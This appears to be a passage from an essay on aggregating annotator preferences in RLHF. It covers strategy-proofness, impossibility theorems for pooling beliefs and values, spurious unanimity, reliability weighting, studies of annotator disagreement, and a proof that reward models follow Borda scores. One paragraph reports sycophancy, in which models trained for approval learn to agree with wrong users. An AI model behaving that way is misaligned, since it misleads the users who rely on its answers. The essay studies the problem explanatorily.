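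Rankings are open to manipulation too. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any rule that always picks a single winner from at least three possible winners either makes someone a dictator or sometimes rewards a dishonest ranking. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may be less tempted to misreport their preferences when they don't know what others prefer or which rule will apply, and Dietrich and List add that some people care about being truthful. Annotators who know nothing about how developers use their labels may have little reason to distort them, but an annotator who learned that fast answers counted as strong preferences could exaggerate a preference by answering faster.

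The median removes the incentive to exaggerate a single rating, as the earlier example about bluntness showed. Conitzer and colleagues call the median strategy-proof, provided each rater cares only about bringing it closer to their true rating.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends this idea to training a policy. Its algorithm estimates a separate reward function for each annotator, cautiously estimates how well a policy would do under each one, and favours policies with a high median estimate. An annotator can still gain by lying, but ignoring logarithmic factors, their gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features in the reward function and n is the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut this limit to a tenth. The guarantee applies only to reward functions that are linear in those features, and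 the paper also shows that discouraging lies can conflict with choosing the best policy for the group.

The median is hard to shift by exaggerating because it doesn't depend on how far each rating is from the middle. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect sincere differences in intensity. If 60% of people gain 1 from response y, the median gain is 1 whether the other 40% lose 1 or 3.

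## Can a group average its beliefs and its values separately?

Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but annotators often don't. If a group handles this disagreement by pooling its beliefs with one rule and its values with another, then choosing the response with the highest expected value, it can reject a response that every member prefers.

Suppose a response recommends that a clinic try a new treatment. Annotator 1 thinks the treatment will probably work and wants it to. Annotator 2 thinks it will probably fail and wants it to fail, perhaps because failure would end a research programme they object to.

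| | Chance it works | Value if it works | Value if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group, using averages | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both annotators prefer the recommendation to a neutral answer that each values at 0.1. But the group scores the recommendation at 0, so it picks the neutral answer and violates the Pareto condition.

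### Why unequal weights don't help

Let v be annotator 1's weight in the pooled belief and w their weight in the pooled values. The group's chance of success is then 0.1 + 0.8v, and it values success at 2w − 1 and failure at 1 − 2w. Multiplying this out gives

group's expected value = 0.8 × (2v − 1) × (2w − 1)

If both weights are 0.7, the recommendation is worth 0.128 to the group, slightly more than the neutral answer's 0.1. But if each annotator valued the neutral answer at 0.7 instead, they would both still prefer the recommendation, and the group would reject it again. For the group to choose the recommendation whenever the neutral answer is worth less than 0.8 to both annotators, the product (2v − 1)(2w − 1) must equal 1. This happens only if v and w are both 1 or both 0, so one annotator supplies all of the group's beliefs and values.

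Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved a version that isn't limited to weighted averages. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share and that its choices satisfy the Pareto condition. Under these assumptions, the only way to pool beliefs is to adopt one member's beliefs.

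Dropping the requirement to pool beliefs and values separately doesn't solve the problem. In 1989 Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish found that when two people differ in both, the only preferences that maximise expected utility and respect everything the two agree on are those of one person or the other. A 1991 sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, let the value of a prize depend on circumstances, as an umbrella's value depends on the weather, and still found that compromises exist only under very restrictive conditions.

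*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) covers groups of any size. If the group is only required to follow its members when they all strictly prefer the same option, it must take its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. A stronger Pareto condition also requires the group to respect unanimous indifference and to side with anyone who has a preference that nobody opposes. No group preference can meet this condition unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Both results need technical assumptions, which exclude cases such as one member's beliefs being an average of the others'.

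So a group that doesn't want a dictator has to overrule some unanimous preferences or stop maximising expected utility. It could do the latter by averaging each person's expected value, which always respects unanimity and gives the recommendation a value of 0.8. But this rule gives both a guaranteed success and a guaranteed failure a value of 0, so no probability of success can justify the 0.8. Like the gap in the GDP example, the 0.8 is a covariance. It arises because the annotator who values success is also the one who expects it.

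### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin thought the Pareto condition should be dropped. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), which dates from 1997, describes a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, and they welcome that. The rest expect it to bring a little convenience and leave their way of life intact, which is what they want. Everyone supports the bridge, but Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, since the two groups agree only because they hold opposed beliefs and opposed values. An outside organisation deciding whether to fund the bridge can't adopt both sets of reasons, so the agreement gives it no reason to do so or to refuse.

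The treatment example supports this diagnosis. Whether the treatment works or fails, one annotator gets 1 and the other gets −1, an average of 0. The neutral answer would have given each of them 0.1. If we weight the annotators equally, the recommendation is certain to turn out worse than the neutral answer, and they agree on it only because each expects to be the one who gets 1.

Mongin shows that if two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices, provided we can divide events as finely as we like.

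Mongin also applies the term "spurious unanimity" to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group supports it for the first effect despite the second, and the other does the reverse. Averaging their utilities still gives the unanimous choice, so the case against respecting that choice is weaker and depends on Mongin's view that a shared preference has no force without shared reasons.

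### Restricting the Pareto condition

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrated spurious unanimity with a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5. Each is 85% sure he will win, so his expected value from fighting is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10, and he prefers to fight. With averaged values, the duel is worth (1 − 5) / 2 = −2 whoever wins, which is worse than calling it off. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

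They proposed restricting the Pareto condition to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. A lottery decided by a fair coin qualifies, but the duel doesn't. If all members are indifferent between two qualifying options, the group must be too. They proved that a group that maximises expected utility meets this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities, with the probability weights summing to one. Some weights could be negative without further conditions.

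The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The part about probabilities is more surprising, because the condition doesn't cover options that depend on disputed events. If everyone gives an event a probability of one half, everyone is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event one half. Now suppose annotator 1 gives events A and B a probability of 0.9 each, annotator 2 gives them 0.1 each, and the group thinks A is more likely than B. If we can divide events finely enough, there is a third event whose probability, for each annotator and for the group, is half the probability of A plus half the probability that B doesn't happen. Annotator 1 gives it 0.45 + 0.05 and annotator 2 gives it 0.05 + 0.45, so both give it one half, but the group gives it more than one half, which contradicts the first step. The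 group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on its members' probabilities for that event, which is the condition that led to linear pooling earlier.

### What happens when the group learns something

Linear pooling handles new evidence poorly, and Dietrich (2021) showed in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that this can lead a group to abandon its own plans. In his version of the duel, gentleman 1 values winning at 1 and losing at −5, while the reckless gentleman 2 values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Both value not duelling at 0. There are three possibilities: gentleman 1 is stronger, gentleman 2 is stronger, or gentleman 2 has a better weapon and would win. Gentleman 1 gives these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and gentleman 2 gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Then both learn that there is no better weapon.

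| | Chance that 1 wins, before | Value of duel, before | Chance that 1 wins, after | Value of duel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group with linear beliefs | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Group with geometric beliefs | 0.50 | −0.74 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Both versions of the group average values linearly, and both at first reject the duel that the two gentlemen want. The linear group starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the news should raise its probability that gentleman 1 wins to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, which would give the duel a value of 0.08. But averaging the gentlemen's updated beliefs gives a probability of only 0.72, and the duel's value stays negative. A linear group that had planned to accept the duel if it heard this news would therefore reject it after hearing the news. The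 geometric group gets 0.80 whether it pools beliefs before or after the news.

Dietrich proved that a group must average values linearly and beliefs geometrically if it meets four conditions. It must maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, and change its preferences smoothly as its members' preferences change. It must also respect unanimous indifference when its members share all the same beliefs. The theorem holds for any number of possible states except two. With two, the group can also average beliefs linearly, because once news rules out one state, everyone is certain of the other.

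The weight adjustment that Elkin and Pettigrew recommend would also fix the linear group. Gentleman 1 gave "no better weapon" a probability of 0.90 and gentleman 2 gave it 0.30, so their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The average of their updated beliefs is then 0.83, as it should be. But these weights depend on what each person believed before the news. Dietrich points out that weights based only on current beliefs and values can't make linear pooling consistent, unless one person's beliefs get all the weight.

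Geometric pooling doesn't restore the unanimous choice in the treatment example. The annotators' odds of 9 and 1/9 have a geometric mean of 1, so the group still gives the treatment an even chance and rejects it.

### When shared probabilities mislead

People can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. In Dietrich's example, everyone thinks that Brexit would harm the British economy. Some believe that government advisers said so and were right, while others believe that the advisers denied it and were wrong. Gilboa and colleagues' condition would still require the group to respect preferences based on this agreement. Dietrich's condition wouldn't, because it applies only when people agree about everything, including the advisers.

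Mongin's urn example shows how badly a shared probability can mislead. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then says how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls (none or two). Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the other person would have to have drawn one too. If both say 10%, both drew white, and the number is certainly even. Yet linear and geometric pooling both give 10%.

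Geometric pooling can get this right if the two people pool their beliefs about each possible pair of draws. Each person knows they drew white, so they rule out every pair in which they drew black. "Both white" is then the only pair that both people consider possible, and the geometric pool gives it a probability of 100%. The linear pool still gives it 10%.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to deriving both averages from one theorem, because they see what the group should believe as a question about evidence and how to weigh people's interests as an ethical question. They therefore look for a Pareto condition, a requirement to respect unanimous preferences, that settles only the ethical question. Their condition covers bets on events that people consider about equally likely even when their other beliefs differ. For example,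 people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will still agree that its tenth decimal digit is about as likely to be even as odd. They prove that respecting unanimous preferences about such bets is enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, and that it places no limits on the group's beliefs. A developer who accepted this argument could add up values and still choose a belief-pooling rule to suit what each annotator knows.

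### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Real annotators may have only a rough idea of whether a treatment will work. In one model, each person has a range of plausible probabilities and prefers an option only if it is at least as good under every probability in the range. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that such a group can satisfy the Pareto condition without ignoring anyone's values, as long as all the ranges share at least one probability.

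That escape fails under a small change to the model. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others. The group then has to ignore somebody's values unless some probability is most plausible to everyone. If one annotator's best guess is 0.65 and another's is 0.66, the impossibility remains even if their ranges overlap almost completely.

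People can agree spuriously even when they hold the same range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Keeping the current policy gives both of them 0. Both think the probability of the first state is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann won't say that the current policy is at least as good as the reform, because if the probability is 0.8, she expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform. Bob won't say so either, because he expects 10 if the probability is 0.2. But the average of their payoffs from the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weights them equally must prefer the current policy.

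Kurata and Nakamura prove that if the group must respect this kind of shared reluctance, it can take everyone's values into account only when all members share one exact probability. They suggest respecting the reluctance only when people don't disagree about the value of the outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob now want the same things, but Ann puts the probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and Bob between 0.2 and 0.3. For every pair of probabilities, one from Ann's range and one from Bob's, the group's range must include some weighted average of the two, so the group can't just adopt 0.8.

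### Spurious agreement in a reward model

A preference label already combines a belief with a value, so a developer who has only labels can't average the two separately. Suppose half the annotators resemble annotator 1 and half resemble annotator 2. All of them prefer the recommendation to the neutral answer by 0.7, so under the Bradley–Terry model each picks it 67% of the time. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels will score the recommendation 0.7 above the neutral answer, whereas averaging beliefs and values separately would put it 0.1 below.

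The reward model has in effect averaged everyone's expected values, which respects unanimity but doesn't maximise expected utility. If the same annotators compared the neutral answer with a guaranteed success, they would choose the neutral answer about 52% of the time. They would also choose it about 52% of the time over a guaranteed failure. In the pooled labels, trying the treatment therefore ranks above the neutral answer, even though both possible results of the treatment rank below the neutral answer.

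To detect the problem, developers would have to find out why people chose as they did, for instance by asking about facts and values separately. Measuring how strongly people feel wouldn't reveal it, because these annotators do prefer the recommendation by 0.7. Filtering out disputed items wouldn't reveal it either, since annotators who shared the same beliefs and values would produce the same 67–33 split.

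Some economists doubt that we can identify spurious unanimity at all. If the value of an outcome can depend on circumstances, a person's choices are compatible with many combinations of beliefs and values. According to Dietrich, Sprumont (2018) responds by rejecting the idea of spurious unanimity and keeping the full Pareto condition. The argument from choices is weaker for annotators, because they can also tell developers what they believe.

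We can't infer from the theorems how often this happens in real feedback. Most annotators presumably want medical treatments to work, so the exact pattern in the example may be rare. It seems more likely on political questions, where people often disagree about both what a policy would do and whether that would be good.

### What annotators believe about the model

Annotators also have beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but an annotator who doubts the car's ability has reason to prefer the inland road, even if they care about speed as much as other annotators do.

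Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect labels. They showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks and evened out the groups.

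People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect on ordinary labels is uncertain.

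A simulation tested whether wrong beliefs lead to worse training. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, and it made random moves at a fixed rate. Simulated annotators labelled its routes while assuming a rate of random moves that could be wrong. When the agent never moved at random, annotators who knew this produced a policy with an average return of 7.92, compared with 1.71 for annotators who assumed a 30% rate. When the true rate was 50%, annotators who knew it produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for those who assumed no random moves. Correct beliefs were best at three of the four rates tested, but at a true rate of 10%, annotators who assumed no random moves did better.

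An annotator who prefers a clip of cautious driving may want a faster car but not trust this one, or may trust the car and dislike speed. If the car improves, only the first annotator's label goes out of date, but a reward model fitted to both labels treats them alike. If all the annotators have seen the same misleading demonstration, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more such annotators won't average it away. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the agent's known limitations, or collecting labels throughout training and regularly showing annotators how the latest version behaves.

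## Are annotators giving evidence or casting votes?

If a video of a crash gives annotators a false impression of a car, developers can correct the impression and get better labels. But an annotator who just dislikes speed hasn't made a mistake that developers can correct. Whether developers should outvote that annotator, ignore them or give them a say depends on what the labels are for, and Coyne argues that developers rarely make this explicit.

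### What a label is for

Coyne describes three roles for annotators, each of which calls for a different procedure. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment, labelling cases as the designers would if they had time. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, like members of a small legislature, so that their choice gives developers a reason to act whether or not it is evidence of anything.

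| Role | Whom to recruit | Agreement among annotators | Merging the labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | A useful check | Majority verdict usually enough | Tone |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | A useful check | Majority verdict defensible | Medication dose |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community | Not a sign of quality | Keep the percentages | Offensiveness |
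| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not a sign of quality | A question of fairness | Political controversy |

In the paracetamol example, Coyne's approach would treat annotators' judgments about the dose as evidence. It would leave the tone mainly to the designers, because there is no correct tone and a company has a property interest in how its product talks. The man's preference for short answers would then matter only as a guide to what the designers or their customers want.

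Developers have given annotators different roles and haven't always kept those roles separate. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. But they told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and didn't make clear whose standard to use. Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. They also discussed hard cases with the workers in a chat channel, which probably made the workers' judgments less independent.

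Some roles for annotators are incompatible. For example, a company can't treat annotators as representatives of the public and also dismiss them for disagreeing with its staff. Coyne warns that a company that tries to do both may appear to share responsibility for its model's behaviour while keeping control of it. As a remedy, Coyne proposes collecting and merging labels separately for each quality, though someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

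### Voting rules as estimates

The idea that votes are evidence dates from the eighteenth century. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young (1994) contrasts "relativists", who see voting as a compromise between people's values, with "rationalists" such as Condorcet, who see votes as imperfect judgments about which option is best. A rationalist looks for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the answer that would make the observed votes most probable.

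Suppose 100 people vote 55–45 for A over B, and each has an independent 60% chance of picking the better option. This result is then (0.6/0.4)^(55 − 45) ≈ 58 times as likely if A is better than if B is better.

The same reasoning can resolve a Condorcet cycle. In one of Young's examples, 60 voters judge which policy would reduce crime most per dollar: more police (A), longer sentences (B) or training for ex-convicts (C). A gets 33 votes against B's 27, B gets 42 against C's 18, and C gets 35 against A's 25. If voters are equally likely to be right about every pair, and more likely right than wrong, the best estimate is the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. That is B, C, A, which agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 votes, compared with 100 for A, B, C. This ranking goes against only the narrowest majority, which put A above B. Arrow's theorem still applies, because the votes about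 C help decide the order of A and B.

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, which dates from 2005, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) asked which voting rules give the maximum likelihood estimate of the correct outcome when voters err independently. They proved that every rule that awards points by position, including the Borda count, does so for some pattern of errors. With three responses, the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Its winner is the maximum likelihood estimate if annotators rank the best response first, second or last with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1. If a given response is the best, each extra point a vote gives it doubles the probability of that vote, so the response with the most points makes the votes most probable.

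Some other voting rules can't be interpreted as maximum-likelihood estimates from independent votes. The Bucklin rule, for example, counts first choices, then adds second choices and so on until an option has a majority. It can produce the same winner in two groups of voters and a different winner when the groups merge. A maximum-likelihood estimate from independent votes can't do this, because two sets of evidence that favour the same answer still favour it when combined.

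Even if a voting rule works as an estimate, there may be no correct answer to estimate. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) reports a theorem that a voting rule maximises total utility, for some way of assigning utilities to votes, exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some pattern of errors. The two descriptions are close because the logarithm of a product of probabilities is a sum, which we can read as a sum of utilities. The same Borda count can therefore be an estimate of the best response or a compromise between tastes.

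### Weighting annotators by reliability

If annotators are giving evidence, better-informed annotators should have more influence. For a choice between two options, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), provided people err independently. A nurse who is right 90% of the time should get 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. She would outweigh five of these less accurate annotators if they all disagreed with her, but not six.

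Developers usually don't know how reliable each annotator is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate this for medical records when nobody knows the true answers:

1. Guess the true answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how often each person gives each label when a particular answer is true.
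3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In step 3, the probability that answer t is true is proportional to

(how common t is) × product over annotators of (chance that this annotator gives their label when t is true)

This can work well for facts. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With five labels per product, the majority verdict was right 87.3% of the time and the Dawid–Skene model was right 94.4% of the time. Part of the gain came from treating the two bad annotators' labels as evidence for the opposite answer. When mediocre annotators replaced them, the model's advantage over majority voting fell to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

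Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the model to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume each comparison has a hidden "true preference", although they say they don't mean to impose one objectively correct answer. They also give a pair less weight in training when reliable annotators disagree about it.

Suppose ten annotators compare 100 pairs of responses, and each would give the same answers if asked again. They all agree on 50 pairs. On the other 50, eight prefer the blunt response and two prefer the sympathetic one. The model treats the majority's choices as the truth, so it estimates the two dissenters' accuracy at 50%. If their disagreements fall evenly between the two possible labels, their votes get a weight of log(0.5/0.5), which is zero, as if they had tossed coins. If they had disagreed with the majority on all 100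 pairs, the model would have counted their votes for sympathy as evidence for bluntness.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated a similar problem with 150 annotators split 80–20 between two groups. Each of 500 items received five labels, and the researchers varied how often the groups disagreed. As disagreement rose, Dawid–Skene and related models still recovered the majority's answers but missed more of the minority's. The paper's own model, also called NUTMEG, allows each group to have its own correct answer, and it recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct answer. But developers have to know which group each annotator belongs to, and the simulated annotators disagreed within a group only when they labelled at random.

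Some methods give a reliability weight to each comparison instead of each annotator. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a weight of 1 means that a label gives the true preference, ½ that it is uninformative, and 0 that it reverses the true preference. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and lowers the weights of those that don't fit. A sincere label from someone with unusual taste could look just like a reversed one.

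### Could moral judgments be beliefs too?

We have assumed so far that values have no correct answer, but some philosophers think moral judgments do. People argue about whether a response is cruel, give reasons, and sometimes conclude that they were mistaken. If moral judgments are beliefs about moral facts, an annotator who calls a response harmful is giving evidence, and averaging should cancel errors as it does for judgments about a dose.

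Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a response is harmful, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, and they vote 60–40 that it is. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. But if the labels express what people want, the 40 still want something different, and no calculation shows that they are wrong.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine this use of Condorcet's jury theorem and point out that real voters almost never meet its original conditions of competence and independence. Weaker versions of the theorem exist, but someone would have to show that their conditions hold for the moral question at hand, which seems hard. We can look up the right dose to test whether annotators know it, but we can't measure their moral accuracy without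 already knowing the right moral answers. Annotators who grew up with the same moral assumptions may also make the same mistakes.

Steingrüber and Baum raise two further objections to using the theorem as an argument for democracy. A panel of only moral experts could use it too. The theorem also assumes that there is a moral fact to find, but many people favour democratic methods because they are unsure whether there is one.

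The alternative defence is that people affected by an AI system should have a say even if this doesn't make the result more accurate. Steingrüber and Baum describe the aim as a political justification for the system's rules when nobody can prove that the rules are correct. They think the most promising version is that a democratic process prevents illegitimate coercion. Its supporters would need to show that a model's training can coerce its users, that this coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic process would fix it, and that deferring to experts would not.

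Collecting labels doesn't by itself provide this kind of legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum regard RLHF as a technique for putting rules into a model, which leaves open who should choose the rules. Coyne thinks annotators could have authority if they were a random or representative group and the developer agreed to be bound by their choices. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, add that the people affected by a system, most of whom are not annotators, may have views on which labels to use and whose to trust. A pool of crowdworkers recruited for convenience would not meet Coyne's conditions or give those affected a say, however well developers combined its labels.

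The two defences can coexist. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts we may have reason to accept both because they tend to be right and because the jurors were chosen at random.

### How much disagreement is error?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After excluding cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

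Length was the most common cause of disagreement, playing a part in 38% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, prompts with several reasonable interpretations in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, in 14% and 24%. The disputes involving mistakes are most like the one over the paracetamol dose, since one annotator may notice a mistake that another misses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than annotator error. But they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't test whether the annotators would give the same answers again.

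One small retest suggests that people often change their answers when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time, or 59% when their original preference was slight. A 68% match rate would arise if everyone made their usual choice 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, because their two answers would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes would then disagree 32% of the time.

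*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found more extreme cases in PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently. They judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 showed preferences made up on the spot. The cases were selected for inconsistency, so these figures don't measure how common such ratings are overall.

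This instability makes it harder to interpret differences between groups. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts in MultiPref, where two people from each group had judged every pair. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer. Jha therefore focused on 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

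With only two people per group, chance could produce a similar result even if experts and crowdworkers don't want different things. Suppose all four people come from the same population, which splits 80–20 on every pair and never reports a tie. When both groups are unanimous, they will choose opposite winners 11% of the time. To rule out chance, we would need to compare Jha's figure with the reversals between groups formed by mixing experts and crowdworkers at random.

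Much of the disagreement cancelled out in the averages. The two groups' labels gave the same ranking of the six language models in MultiPref. But Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of scores, switching groups would change the ranking 86% of the time. Average judgments can also be very stable when individuals disagree. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), a new group of 30 people judged how likely 30 conclusions were, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original group's.

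Researchers can also ask annotators why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own conflicting labels. Many were compatible because a comment could fit several descriptions. The share marked as errors ranged from 2% to 21%, depending on the question, and most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of a comment. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends matching the remedy to the cause. For example, developers can retrain people who didn't follow the instructions, but they have to fix or remove an item that lacks the information needed to label it.

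### Biases that annotators share

Studies of disagreement can't detect mistakes that everyone makes. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) review evidence that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity or existing beliefs. Language models trained for approval then learn to agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. Kazeev and Phan also argue that annotators who lack expertise in a subject judge answers by fluency, confidence and length.

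A bias like this can make a crowd less accurate than its members. Suppose the correct answer agrees with the user on half of all questions and contradicts the user on the other half. Annotators pick the correct answer 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, so each is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 annotators is almost always right in the first case but right only about 2% of the time in the second, or about 51% overall. If their errors were independent across all questions, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

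Reliability weighting would make this worse. The Dawid–Skene model would treat the majority's agreeable answers as the truth, so an annotator who was always right would seem to be right only half the time and would get roughly the same weight as someone tossing a coin.

Errors can also lean in one direction even when only some annotators make them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that, in a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limit of the scale could explain part of the difference.

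For factual questions, Kazeev and Phan recommend measuring accuracy against outside standards, such as how well a model's forecasts turn out, instead of by annotators' approval. There is no such standard for how long an answer should be. A liking for long answers is a bias if annotators are supposed to judge accuracy, but it is a preference like any other if they are choosing the answer they would want to read.

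## What ranking does a reward model learn from pooled comparisons?

Annotators often disagree when they choose the answers they would want to read, but a reward model has to put all the responses in one order. Suppose 55% of annotators rank the blunt (A), sympathetic (B) and thorough (C) answers about paracetamol in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, yet a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives B the highest score.

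It does so because it ranks responses by Borda score, the share of comparisons a response wins against a randomly drawn alternative:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B loses narrowly to A but beats C every time, and the unanimous win more than makes up for the narrow loss.

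### Why the fit follows the Borda score

The result holds exactly under two idealisations. The data are unlimited, so they give the true share P(y, z) of annotators who prefer y to z. The scores are also free, so the model can change one response's score without changing any other. To keep the algebra short, suppose every pair comes up equally often. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley–Terry loss is

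Loss = − sum over all ordered pairs (y, z) of P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

If we raise the score of one response y slightly, the loss changes at the rate

sum over the other responses z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

sum of P(y, z) = sum of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score multiplied by the number of alternatives, and the right side is the model's prediction of that quantity. The best-fitting scores therefore reproduce each response's overall win rate, even if they get individual pairs wrong.

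To turn this into a ranking, add ½ to both sides, which is what σ gives when a response meets an exact copy of itself. The right side is now a sum over all the responses, including y, and equals f(r(y)), where

f(t) = sum over all responses z of σ(t − r(z))

The function f is the same for every response, and it always rises with t because σ does. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

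The proof covers differences of taste as well as mistakes, because it does not assume that annotators share a true reward or that their disagreements are random errors. It does assume that the best-fitting scores are finite. This fails if one response wins every comparison, because the fit keeps improving as that response's score grows. Adding a small penalty on large scores solves this, and the ranking still follows the Borda score because the penalty only adds another increasing term to f.

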